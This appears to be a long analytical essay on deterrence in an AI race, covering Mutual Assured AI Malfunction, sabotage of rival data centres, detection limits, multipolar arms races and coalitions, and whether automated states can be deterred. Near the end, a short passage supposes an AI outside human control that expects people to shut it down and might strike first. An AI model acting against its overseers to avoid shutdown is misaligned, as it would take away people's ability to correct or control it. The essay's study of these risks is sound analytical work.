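*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives the fullest defence of the idea. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to behave roughly this way whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, because intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign AI laboratories or prepare attacks on their computers. AI projects are also vulnerable. The largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply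 of the best chips for months or years. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, MAIM's proposers predicted that it "will become the default regime".

Their policy advice is meant to make this default less dangerous. Governments would explain in advance which steps they might take, place data centres far from cities, avoid hardening them in ways that look like preparation for a sprint, and eventually allow inspections of one another's computing.

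Mutual assured destruction, which the name MAIM echoes, rests on retaliation after an attack. MAIM instead threatens to act before the rival has done any harm, so it is a threat of preventive attack. Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they drew the parallel for teaching purposes, and that American action against Iran's nuclear programme is a closer one. They want MAIM to last only for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify.

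Deterrence by sabotage assumes that a lead in AI could become dominance. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, questions this because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursive self-improvement could stretch those months into an enormous gap. If the gap stayed small, or if nuclear deterrence survived a large one, rivals would have much less reason to risk a war over a data centre, though they might still attack if they believed a lead would bring dominance.

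### How reliable sabotage has to be

The threat of nuclear retaliation can deter a state even when retaliation is unlikely, because the loss would be so great. Sabotaging an AI project does much less damage. According to Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as it would if rivals wrecked the programme, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to halt.

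Let V be the value of winning dominance, K the cost of the project, and s the chance that sabotage stops it. Going ahead pays when

(1 − s)V > K

If V is 100 and K is 1, sabotage has to work more than 99 percent of the time to deter the project. In the first section's peacetime example, a 1 percent chance of nuclear retaliation was enough.

The danger of war changes this result. If going ahead also brings a chance e of a war that costs D, it pays only when

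(1 − s)V > K + eD

If D is 1,000 and sabotage works half the time, a 5 percent chance of war is enough to deter the project. MAIM would therefore deter mostly through the risk of escalation, which its rules are meant to keep small.

David Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. He thinks sabotage would only delay a determined rival, so the threat would have to extend to targets outside AI. That would replace deterrence by denial with deterrence by punishment, which strategists often consider more likely to escalate. He accepts that a cautious government might still drop a project it expected to lose, even if the gamble was worth taking on average.

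Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage helps even against a state that races anyway. That state would have to spend time and money on protection, it might choose less dangerous research methods, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

Delay may also be worth more than the formula suggests, because the projects are competing for a lead over one another. An attack that delayed the leader by six months would nearly erase a seven-month lead, but the leader could retaliate in kind and restore the gap. Abecassis reports that in tabletop exercises the American and Chinese sides have commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects have continued more slowly. He had not seen even physical strikes halt AI development in these exercises, though he notes that the sample is small.

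### A line that both sides can see

Abecassis lists seven conditions for deterrence and thinks MAIM's largest failures concern the line that a rival must not cross. A state should be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, others should be able to see when it crosses, and everyone should know where the line is.

If states wait to sabotage a rival until its AI systems are improving themselves without human help, they would be acting very late, perhaps just before the rival gains the advantage they fear. AI also speeds up research gradually, so a state could approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. Laboratories cannot reliably predict what their next model will do, and they can make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools. Foreign spies would usually know less than the laboratory.

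Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, which outsiders can watch. This would delay the other benefits of advanced AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which is enough time to act. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, and that this uncertainty restrains it.

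In both examples, though, the victim notices the act. A government knows when its power grid has failed or a jet has entered its airspace. MAIM would have to work when a government was unsure both how it would respond and whether its rival had done anything.

Jason Ross Arnold examines this second uncertainty in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Agencies that count chips and data centres can miss progress that comes from better algorithms, and a breakthrough might arrive faster than they can assess it. They would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories, some spread over several sites. Spying can provoke a crisis, since an intruder who measures a rival's progress can also steal its methods. A state that feared sabotage would have reason to plant false evidence that it was lagging in AI.

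Suppose a rival has a 2 percent chance of starting a recursion in a given year. An intelligence agency detects 90 percent of recursions and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of years without one. When the agency raises an alarm, a recursion is under way only about 27 percent of the time.

The escalation ladder partly solves this problem, because a mild response needs less certainty. Suppose a recursion would do the watching state 100 units of harm, and sabotage would prevent it. A cyberattack that brings that state 2 units of expected harm is worthwhile if the chance of a recursion is above 2 percent, while a missile strike that brings it 60 units is worthwhile only above 60 percent. An alarm that is right 27 percent of the time would justify the cyberattack but not the missile strike, though nearly three in four of those cyberattacks would hit projects that had broken no rule.

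Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, but a government that has publicly promised to sabotage dangerous projects may find it harder to hold back when it gets a doubtful warning.

Inspections would reduce the errors, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to win access for inspectors. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a rival for crossing a line if it needs inspectors to detect the crossing. It could instead threaten to sabotage other targets, such as ordinary AI services, but he notes that states resist such blackmail and that a state forced to admit inspectors would have reason to stage what they saw.

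### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Abecassis is also sceptical of cyberattacks, because developers can restore a damaged model to its last good version, and operators can cut the power before malicious software has spread through different kinds of machines. He notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached.

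Delaney points out that a saboteur may not have to destroy anything. If China claimed to have hidden malicious code in an American training run, American commanders might not trust the model with military work, and a lead in AI would be worth much less. At the other extreme, a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could damage electronics across the United States and set AI back by years. That threat would be effective, but carrying it out would begin a nuclear war.

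A state that sabotaged a rival's project would also have to accept the consequences. Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, notes that law may permit a pre-emptive war but usually forbids a preventive one. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect norms to change as governments grasp the stakes, and remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms may well change, but the threat has to be believable before a recursion starts, and at that point the rival's leaders may still be judging it by the old norms.

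Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM works even if victims cannot tell who attacked them, because the risk of losing the project deters them either way. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that early, mild attacks would show a rival that it had crossed a line, because if a training run fails for no apparent reason, its owners learn nothing about what other powers will tolerate.

The threat is also weaker against a state that is behind in the race. Mueller observes that such a state might accept losing its own AI projects in order to destroy a rival's more valuable ones, so the leader cannot count on deterring it by threatening to respond in kind. Russia has the least AI to lose, and Hendrycks and Khoja concede that it might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

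Delaney divides the case for MAIM into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the ones before it hold. For simplicity, he treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur.

| Claim | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | A small lead could grow quickly once AI does the research | Nuclear deterrence may survive | 70% |
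| China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | China cannot trust promises about what America would do afterwards | China fears escalation, or hopes to catch up by copying | 60% |
| The United States backs down | The public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | Work could continue at hardened or scattered sites | 60% |

Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. The figures are one analyst's judgements, and small changes in them change the result a lot. It would be 51 percent if each were 80 percent, and about 13 percent if each were 50 percent. The second claim also requires actual attacks, so it leaves out the outcome in which deterrence works best, where the United States expects sabotage and so never races, and China never has to carry it out.

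### Protection, threats and reassurance

A state that gives up a dangerous project has to expect something in return, above all that its rivals will neither attack it nor race ahead of it. Delaney thinks China would probably accept limits on its own AI, since sabotaging American work while racing ahead itself would invite escalation. A promise about how a state will use its lead is harder to make. He suggests that the United States could adopt rules that forbid its AI to help overthrow foreign governments and require it to block attempts to build an AI without that rule, but he doubts that Washington would accept such tight constraints.

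Sabotage set off by false alarms would weaken deterrence, because a government that expects foreign hackers to damage its training runs no matter what it builds has little reason to build something safer.

Mueller describes three ways for a state to prevent attacks on its own AI.

| Approach | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Protect and pre-empt | Air defences, hidden or hardened data centres, spare capacity, striking the attacker's forces first | The state pays in advance, and attackers look for whatever it left unprotected |
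| Threaten and respond | Retaliation against the attacker's own territory | Rivals may not believe it for small attacks, and it fails if nobody can identify the attacker |
| Reassure and reward | Inspections, shared technology, leaving one's own AI open to attack | Governments break promises, and rivals judge them by their past conduct |

Protection works only if an attack takes effort or carries risk for the attacker. If a cyberattack involves almost none of either, a rival may as well try one with a tiny chance of success. Threats of retaliation are most believable against a large strike, which the victim could easily trace and which might lead to nuclear war. They are least believable against the small, deniable attacks at the bottom of MAIM's escalation ladder, although attacks that are easy to hide may also do less damage.

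The approaches partly conflict, because a government cannot hide and harden its data centres as much as possible while leaving them exposed to reassure its rivals. Mueller adds that exposure reassures rivals only if they believe they could inflict real damage, which would be hard to arrange in the United States, where many private companies own the AI industry. Some measures, such as getting better at tracing attacks, conflict with little else. Mueller also recommends that whoever leads the race avoid exaggerating AI's military power to a nervous rival, but companies looking for investors have good reasons to exaggerate it.

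### Mutual restraint as an alternative

The main replies of 2026 come from RAND, and they reject both the threat of sabotage and the vulnerability to it that MAIM requires. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI. He would back the promise with better intelligence, continued investment so that neither side falls far behind, and a broad programme to make AI systems and society harder to disrupt. He accepts that promises alone would not be enough because the two governments trust each other so little.

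Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want a more resilient AI industry and ways to counter a rival's fast-changing AI-enabled forces. Their strategy is meant to avoid disaster however the race goes, so that leaders still have choices afterwards. It is not meant to win the race or slow it.

These proposals suit a gradual transition. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, with years between many discoveries and their practical use. No power would then suddenly gain control over the rest, so none would have a reason to attack to prevent that. He concedes that a single profound threshold could change this.

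If recursive self-improvement did give one power a sudden lead, hardened data centres would protect that rapid advance as well as the power's other AI work. A rival that could no longer interrupt the leader's project might turn to its nuclear forces sooner. Mazarr proposes preventing either side from falling far behind, which works only if investment can close the gap in time.

MAIM depends just as heavily on the pace of takeoff. As Delaney notes, a very fast takeoff would surprise the rival before it could act, and a very slow one might never give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. The threat of sabotage is most useful if takeoff lasts months to a few years. Since nobody knows the pace yet, a government has reason to prefer measures that help at any pace, such as inspections and tracing attacks, over committing now to either exposed or hardened data centres.

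### After several powers have superintelligence

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) was meant to prevent a rival from acquiring superintelligence, which has already happened more than once if several powers hold it. A trained model is a set of files, so its owner can keep copies wherever it has computers. Even if a rival could destroy each site that holds a copy with 90 percent probability, independently of the others, its chance of destroying every copy would fall with each additional site.

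| Sites with a copy | Chance of destroying every copy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 81% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 50 | 0.5% |

If a power kept copies of its superintelligence in many places, a rival trying to remove it would have to succeed almost perfectly, as in a disarming strike. A flaw shared by all the copies could still disable them together, so dispersal protects a power better if it also runs several different models.

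An attacker could still reduce what the surviving copies can do, because they need chips and electricity. A power that lost nine-tenths of its data centres would have a tenth as much AI labour, and might therefore lose a race to develop new weapons. By then, however, the same data centres would probably be running its factories, hospitals and armed forces, so destroying them would be hard to distinguish from a general war.

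Rivals might threaten sabotage to prevent the next large lead, rather than superintelligence itself. They could watch for some signs of such a lead, such as new chip factories or thousands of interceptors going into orbit. They would struggle to detect a better algorithm that AI researchers had found on computers scattered across a continent. They could still threaten to destroy a missile shield before its owner finished it, but that would be an ordinary threat of preventive attack.

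Dispersal would also allow retaliation, which MAIM, the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, lacks. A power whose AI survives an attack can strike back at the attacker's data centres and networks. Mueller thinks AI may make societies vulnerable enough for deterrence to resemble nuclear deterrence to some degree. If each side could wreck the other's AI economy even after being struck first, the result would be closer to mutual assured destruction than MAIM is. This deterrent would be weaker if superintelligent defenders could repair their systems within hours, and most of the threatened punishment would then still come from nuclear weapons.

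The most dangerous period may come while a power is copying its models from two sites to fifty. It has reason to do this quickly and in secret, and its rivals have reason to strike before it finishes.

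## What changes when there are three or more powers

Most of the calculations so far have involved two powers. A multipolar world will probably have more, and each newcomer could go to war with every power already there. With n powers, the number of pairs that could fight is

n(n − 1) ÷ 2

Rivals could also act together, and the number of different groups that might attack any one power is 2^(n−1) − 1.

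| Powers | Pairs that could fight | Groups of rivals one power might face |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 15 | 31 |
| 9 (today's nuclear states) | 36 | 255 |

Most of these combinations will never matter. The political scientist Frank Wayman points out in *Bipolarity and War* (1984) that in one count of the world's blocs in 1960, adding a bloc of Finland and Mongolia raised the number of pairs from 45 to 55, just as adding NATO would have. Still, if every pair of great powers had the same 1 percent chance of war in a given year, three powers would face about a 3 percent chance of at least one war and six about 14 percent. Theorists disagree about whether each pair's chance stays the same as the number of powers grows.

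### Planning against two rivals at once

The United States and Russia each deploy about 1,800 warheads, while China deploys perhaps 34. For now, American planners can treat China as a small addition to Russia. If China deployed 1,000, the United States would need about 1,000 more warheads to match both rivals combined. Russia would then face about 2,800 American warheads as well as China's 1,000, and would have its own reason to build more.

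Short of disarming completely, three powers cannot end an arms race if each insists on matching the other two combined. If their forces are a, b and c, their demands are a ≥ b + c, b ≥ a + c and c ≥ a + b. Adding these gives a + b + c ≥ 2(a + b + c), which is true only if all three forces are zero.

All three powers could have a secure second strike, but the possibility of a joint attack makes this harder. Suppose a power has 1,000 warheads and each rival can destroy 80 percent of whatever it attacks. An attack by one rival would leave 200 warheads, and an attack by both would leave 40. Submarines at sea largely avoid this problem, because an attacker who cannot find them gains little from an ally's extra warheads.

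Arms races can also spread from one pair of rivals to another, even if no government wants a race with all the others. The United States might build a missile shield to defend against North Korea. China could respond by building more missiles, which would worry India, and India's response would worry Pakistan.

### How a third power discourages attack

A state that strikes one rival uses up forces that were deterring another. Aiming four warheads at each of China's silos would take about as many warheads as American long-range missiles carry today. That would leave the United States with only the weapons for its aircraft to deter Russia. It could load its reserve warheads first, but that takes time, and Russia and China would probably notice.

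A third power also reduces what an attacker can gain. Disarming Russia would not let the United States dominate the world if China could still retaliate. An attacker facing two rivals would need to be about 99.6 percent sure of avoiding devastating retaliation from each to be 99.2 percent sure overall, as in the first section's peacetime example, if the chances were independent. A single breakthrough that exposed every power's submarines would remove much of this extra protection.

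Weaker powers can combine as well. Suppose power A has 50 units of force, B has 40 and C has 30, and they fight by Lanchester's rule, the rule used for drones in the section on conventional war. A would beat either rival alone. But if it fought B first, it would have 30 units left, the same as C. If B and C fought together from the start, they would destroy A and have about 49 of their 70 units left.

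But the coalition may not form, because B and C each have a reason to let the other do the fighting, and A can offer one of them a share of the winnings. Any two of the three can beat the third, so even C, the weakest, can help decide who wins. Kenneth Waltz recalls in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988) that Bethmann Hollweg, Germany's chancellor in 1914, and later Hitler both hoped their opponents would not unite.

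### The three-player duel

Game theorists use a three-player duel to show how weakness can protect a player. *Quantum two and three person duels*, by Flitney and Abbott, begins with the ordinary version, in which Alice hits her target a third of the time, Bob hits two thirds of the time, and Charles never misses. They take turns firing in that order until one is left.

Bob and Charles each see the other as the greater danger, so they aim at each other. If Alice hit Bob, Charles would kill her on his next turn. She therefore does best to fire into the air until one of them is dead, because she then gets the first shot at the survivor. Bob kills Charles two thirds of the time, and Alice then beats Bob three times in seven. Otherwise Charles kills Bob, and Alice has a one-third chance of hitting Charles before he kills her. Her overall chance is

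(2/3 × 3/7) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 25/63, or about 40%

| | Chance of hitting | Chance of being the only survivor |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 33% | 40% |
| Bob | 67% | 38% |
| Charles | 100% | 22% |

The result does not depend on Alice going first. In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral choose the next shooter at random. Players who hit 100, 80 and 50 percent of the time survive 29, 35 and 36 percent of the time, respectively. Adding more players lowers the best shot's chances further, because everyone else aims at that player.

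If all three players never miss and have unlimited ammunition, nobody fires, because the surviving opponent would immediately kill whoever fired first. This is the closest the game comes to a stable multipolar world.

A power that leads in AI is in roughly Charles's position, and a weaker one might do best to stay out of the leaders' quarrels, as Alice does. But the game assumes that each shot hits one target, and a superintelligent leader that could attack all its rivals at once would take away Alice's advantage. The game also assumes that a dead player cannot shoot back. A nuclear power with a second strike can retaliate after being attacked, which makes attacking it less attractive than firing is in the game. Finally, the game assumes that each player prefers fewer of the others to survive. If the players cared only about their own survival, none would need to fire.

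### Blaming the wrong state

When there are only two powers and one suffers a hidden attack, the other is the obvious suspect. With three powers there are two suspects, and with six there are five. If all the suspects seem equally likely at first, investigators might then find evidence that is ten times as likely if one particular state is guilty as if any other is. They can then be about 91 percent sure of that state's guilt if there are two suspects, but only about 71 percent sure if there are five.

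A government that wants to be 90 percent sure before it retaliates would act in the first case but not in the second. An attacker that expects this has less reason to fear retaliation. The problem is worst for cyberattacks, engineered diseases and hidden nuclear devices, which are harder to trace than a missile launched from a silo.

Uncertain blame also creates an opportunity for catalytic war, in which a third party provokes a war between two others. In the example with 50, 40 and 30 units, C would lose to either A or B alone. But if A and B fight each other first, A is left with 30 units, and C can then fight A on even terms.

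A third power, C, might break into B's early-warning network during a crisis, using tools and habits copied from A. If that raised B's estimate of the chance of an imminent attack from 5 percent to 15 percent, and B was prepared to strike first above 10 percent, the forgery could start a war. AI could make such forgeries easier, for example by imitating another country's code or its generals' voices. It could also help investigators expose them.

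Provoking a nuclear war between two rivals would be reckless, since failed harvests and fallout could ruin the provoker too, and both victims might turn on it if they discovered the trick. A state would be more tempted to provoke a less violent conflict. Under MAIM, for example, a state in third place could sabotage the leader's AI project, plant evidence implicating the runner-up, and hope that the two would spend months damaging each other's data centres.

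Prompt contact between governments makes such tricks harder. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 leaves out Russia, which might be either a suspect or a provoker. A separate channel for each pair would mean three channels for three powers and 15 for six, so a shared one would be more practical.

### Two great powers or many

Deutsch and Singer made the classic argument for many powers in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964). They expected wars to become rarer and less intense as a world moved away from two dominant powers, because each pair of powers would become less dangerous even as the number of pairs grew. With several powers, an opponent on one issue can be an ally on another, and states outside a quarrel can mediate. Governments also have limited attention. A power with one rival can concentrate on it entirely,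 but a power with five can give each only a fifth of its attention on average, which may be too little to sustain an arms race.

Superintelligence weakens the point about attention, because a state could assign a separate team of AI analysts to each rival. Human leaders' attention would still be scarce, unless they also let AI make the decisions. Deutsch and Singer also acknowledged that their argument left out radical changes in the quantity or effectiveness of weapons, and AI might bring such changes.

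In their model, a balance among many powers also eventually destroys itself, though more slowly than a world split into two tight blocs. They pointed to the Italian city-states, whose number fell from 70 or 80 to ten between 1300 and 1527.

Waltz thought that a world with two powers was safer than one with several. Each of the two knows where the danger lies and responds promptly, because nobody else will. With many powers, responsibility is unclear, and a state may wrongly expect others to act or to stay out. He accepted that two powers tend to overreact, but thought that this leads at worst to unnecessary weapons and limited wars, while miscalculation among many powers can lead to a great war.

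The other half of Waltz's case is that great powers depend more on their allies in a world of several powers than in a world of two. In 1914 Germany could not risk losing Austria-Hungary, so it had to follow its ally into war. In 1956 the United States was so much stronger than Britain and France that it could oppose their attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal without endangering itself. Waltz (2000) added that the strength and cohesion of coalitions are hard to estimate. His main evidence was the Cold War, though, which is a single case, and nuclear weapons may explain its outcome just as well as the number of powers does.

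Wayman argues that the two sides are partly discussing different things. One is whether power is concentrated in two states or spread among several, and the other is whether alliances form two tight blocs or a looser pattern. He tested both on the great powers between 1815 and 1965. Power was spread out, with the top two states holding less than half of all great-power capabilities, about 34 percent of the time. About 27 percent of the wars began in those years, so wars were no more frequent than when power was concentrated. But three quarters of the wars that began when power was spread out were large, compared with a quarter of those that began when two states held most of it.

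His results on alliances are less clear. In the twentieth century a shift towards two blocs tended to come before war, as Deutsch and Singer would expect, but in the nineteenth century the opposite was true. Bueno de Mesquita, who counted blocs among all states, found more war in the twentieth century when there were more blocs. The sample is small, and two world wars account for much of the pattern, so these results are better evidence that great wars are possible among many powers than of how often they would happen.

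### Coalitions among AI powers

The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), asks whether one AI system would end up controlling everything or many would coexist. He expects that a leading AI could beat any single rival but not a coalition of them. He compares this to multiplayer strategy games such as Civilization, where players join forces to contain an empire that is growing out of control and usually settle into two alliances of nearly equal strength that stay at war.

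The coalition works only if the leader has not already outgrown it. Suppose every power doubles in strength every T months, and the leader is L months ahead of its equally matched rivals. The leader is then 2^(L/T) times as strong as each rival. The table sets L to seven months, Pimpale's estimate of the United States' lead over China.

| Months for power to double | Leader's strength compared with each rival | Rivals needed to outweigh it |
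|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.5 times | 2 |
| 6 | 2.2 times | 3 |
| 4 | 3.4 times | 4 |
| 2 | 11 times | 12 |

Two rivals can therefore contain the leader only if its lead is shorter than the time its power takes to double. Power here means what a state can use in a conflict, which may grow much more slowly than its AI's test scores. Millidge thinks slow growth is more likely, because training a new model takes three to six months and obtaining chips and electricity takes longer. He admits that power could grow faster if an AI could improve its skills without retraining.

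A coalition also takes time to form. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on possible endings to the AI race, imagines that rivals catch the leader making a secret bid for dominance. The leader offers them token concessions and uses the extra months to finish. The essay notes that foreign inspections of the Soviet biological weapons programme came two years after a defector revealed it. A similar delay would be too long if the leader needed only one year to finish.

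Millidge recognises that his comparison with games is limited, because players communicate instantly and care only about beating one another, while real states may prefer to trade. He suggests that AI powers could agree to divide the resources of space according to their strength on Earth. But a leader that could stop its rivals from launching spacecraft might take nearly all of those resources without conquering anyone.

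If his prediction of two equal alliances is right, the result would resemble Europe in 1914, with several great powers of similar strength committed to rival blocs. In Wayman's data, wars were larger when power was spread out, and in the twentieth century they tended to follow the formation of blocs. The coalition that prevents one power from ruling the world could therefore make a very large war more likely.

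### Letting several states stop a project

One proposed extension of MAIM would give several sovereign states an agreed way to stop a dangerous AI project. An international body would gather most of the world's advanced chips at a few remote sites, develop AI there and share the results. It could cut off members that broke the rules. The members would also hold remote off-switches, and perhaps 30 percent of them acting together could use these without the body's consent. As a last resort, any state strong enough could bomb the sites.

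If any three of ten members could halt a project, a dangerous project could continue only if at least eight declined to act. Suppose each member independently recognises a real danger 60 percent of the time and mistakes a harmless project for a dangerous one 10 percent of the time.

| Members needed to stop a project | Chance of stopping a dangerous one | Chance of stopping a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
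| 1 | over 99.9% | 65% |
| 3 | 99% | 7% |
| 6 | 63% | about 0.01% |

A threshold of three is a weaker compromise than it looks because the members would not judge independently. Allies share intelligence and tend to vote together, so they could all miss the same danger or all believe the same forgery. The right to bomb the sites also needs no vote, so the states able to do it belong in the top row. If only three powers joined, a 30 percent threshold would let any one of them switch everything off.

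The leading AI power would have to hand over its chips, and the off-switches would not affect any it hid. Better algorithms would make the hidden chips more useful each year. Supporters hope that states without a lead in AI, especially France and Britain, would press the leaders to join by warning that they might otherwise escalate, eventually to missile strikes. That warning is only as credible as the nuclear forces behind it, and Britain's force depends on one submarine at sea.

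## Whether automated states and AI systems can be deterred

Deterrence by punishment works only on an actor that values something its enemy can destroy. Cold War planners threatened cities, industry, armed forces and leaders. Automation might change how much a government values each of these, because machines could replace the workers and soldiers it depends on, and AI systems could take over some of its decisions.

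In the first section's inequality, D is the loss from retaliation as the attacker sees it. The table keeps the other numbers from the peacetime example and changes only D.

| Loss the attacker expects from retaliation, D | Attack pays if the chance of retaliation is below |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 8% |
| 20 | 40% |
| Under 8 | Attack pays even if retaliation is certain |

A state that puts D at 100 needs to be only 92 percent sure of escaping retaliation, so it could strike with a much smaller technological lead than a state that puts D at 1,000.

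### Leaders who need their citizens less

Even a callous government now has practical reasons to protect its people, who pay its taxes, build its weapons and fight its wars. If AI and robots took over these roles, leaders would lose less if a city were destroyed. Elected leaders would still answer to voters, and most people in power have families and some attachment to their country. An autocrat with a deep bunker and an automated economy would have the fewest reasons for restraint.

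Leaders have claimed to be indifferent to mass death before. Mao Zedong told a meeting in Moscow in 1957 that if half of mankind died in a nuclear war, the other half would remain and imperialism would be gone. Yet when his forces shelled islands held by Taiwan the next year, he ordered them not to fire on American ships. Such claims may be bluffs, and rivals would find it hard to tell.

A government that doesn't care about its own losses, or pretends not to, is probably more dangerous because of how it can bargain than because it might start a war deliberately. Suppose two governments dispute a mineral-rich area of the Moon that each values at 10. A government that counts a war as a loss of 1,000 should accept at most about a 1 percent risk of war to get the area, while one that counts a war as a loss of 100 should accept about 10 percent. The second can keep raising the danger until the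 first gives way. If such contests became common, governments would gain by caring less about their own people.

### Copies, backups and recovery

An AI system might accept losses that no human government would, because its owner can replace lost copies from the dispersed ones described earlier, but nobody can bring back dead people. An AI that cared mostly about the distant future might accept the destruction of 99 percent of its own side if the enemy lost everything, because the remaining 1 percent could rebuild without opposition. If its industry doubles every T years, the time it needs to recover is

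T × log₂(1 ÷ share that survives)

| Share of industry that survives | Industry doubles every year | Industry doubles every 5 years | Industry grows 3% a year, as economies do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 years | 17 years | 78 years |
| 1% | 7 years | 33 years | 156 years |
| 0.1% | 10 years | 50 years | 234 years |

This argument is much weaker if there is a third power. If that power stayed out of the war, it would be 100 times as strong as a survivor left with 1 percent of its industry, and the gap would never close if both grew at the same rate. The argument works best when only two powers exist, or when the attacker can destroy all its rivals at once.

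The formula also assumes that the surviving 1 percent can make everything the whole made. The plants that supply an AI's chips and electricity are much harder to duplicate than its files. Suppose an economy needs 50 kinds of specialised plant and an attack destroys each site with 90 percent probability. With five sites of each kind, at least one kind would almost certainly disappear. With 50 sites of each, there would be a 77 percent chance that every kind survived somewhere. An AI could rebuild what was missing, but recovery would take longer than the table shows. Dispersing a whole industry is also slow and visible, so rivals would have time to respond.

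Until a state had done this, automation could make that state easier to deter. If a country ran its factories, transport and hospitals with AI, the high-altitude nuclear explosions discussed in the section on sabotage could stop them all at once.

Leaders would remain vulnerable too. In 1980 President Carter signed a directive that gave more weight to targeting Soviet leaders and their means of control, on the theory that they valued their own survival and power more than their cities. A rival could threaten the leaders of an automated autocracy in the same way. But killing them would remove the people who could end the war, and fear of such an attack gives leaders a reason to arrange for retaliation that does not depend on them.

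Backups make an AI harder to destroy, but they don't determine what it values. An AI that faithfully served a government that cared about its people would weigh their deaths as that government did. Rendall and colleagues expect leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. If they are right, an AI serving a reckless leader would also be reckless.

An AI outside human control would be the hardest case for deterrence. It might not care about the loss of a city, although it would still need hardware and power. People would have to know its goals to threaten it effectively, but Rendall and colleagues point out that training rewards a system for what it does while leaving its reasons largely unknown. They also see a possible security dilemma in which people fear that the AI is about to gain the upper hand and the AI expects people to shut it down. Each could then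 have a reason to act first, even if both preferred to cooperate.

### Decisions at machine speed

AI advisers might make war less likely because, as Rendall and colleagues suggest, they could be less prone than people to the emotions and mental shortcuts that lead governments to misjudge one another. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. But people who give up control also lose the chance to stop a mistaken launch.

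Rendall and colleagues doubt that AI advice would be reliable before superintelligence. AI improves unevenly, so a system that excels at calculation might miss something people grasp intuitively. It could also absorb its designers' biases, and an enemy could manipulate it. Leaders who did not recognise these limits might rely on it too heavily in a crisis.

Automated forces could also escalate a conflict too quickly for leaders to stop it. The Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days, and the recordings of Kennedy's advisers run to 43 hours. In a future crisis, ten steps of escalation might separate a border clash from the use of nuclear weapons. Leaders would have five days to find a way out if people took twelve hours over each step, but only ten minutes if automated forces responded to each other within a minute. Governments could forbid their systems to pass certain steps without approval,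 but each might fear that an unrestrained rival would win the opening battle. Requiring approval is easiest to accept for nuclear weapons, provided that a state has submarines that could survive an attack and retaliate later.

Most nuclear states have promised such a pause in some form. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine, all but Israel and North Korea, have said humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations*, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden jointly affirmed the principle in 2024, and Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgment plays a decisive role. An American defence official repeated the commitment in February 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*.

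Promises of human control are vague. A person "in the loop" must approve an action before it happens, while a person "on the loop" watches and can intervene. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) reports that national positions, and the meaning of these terms, remain unclear. Even a strict promise covers only the final decision, and a president with five minutes to make it would depend on the threats the software had identified and the responses it had offered. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* calls the principle necessary but "woefully insufficient".

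Rendall and colleagues also doubt that every nuclear power would keep to it. Automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and the Soviet Dead Hand system is a precedent.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

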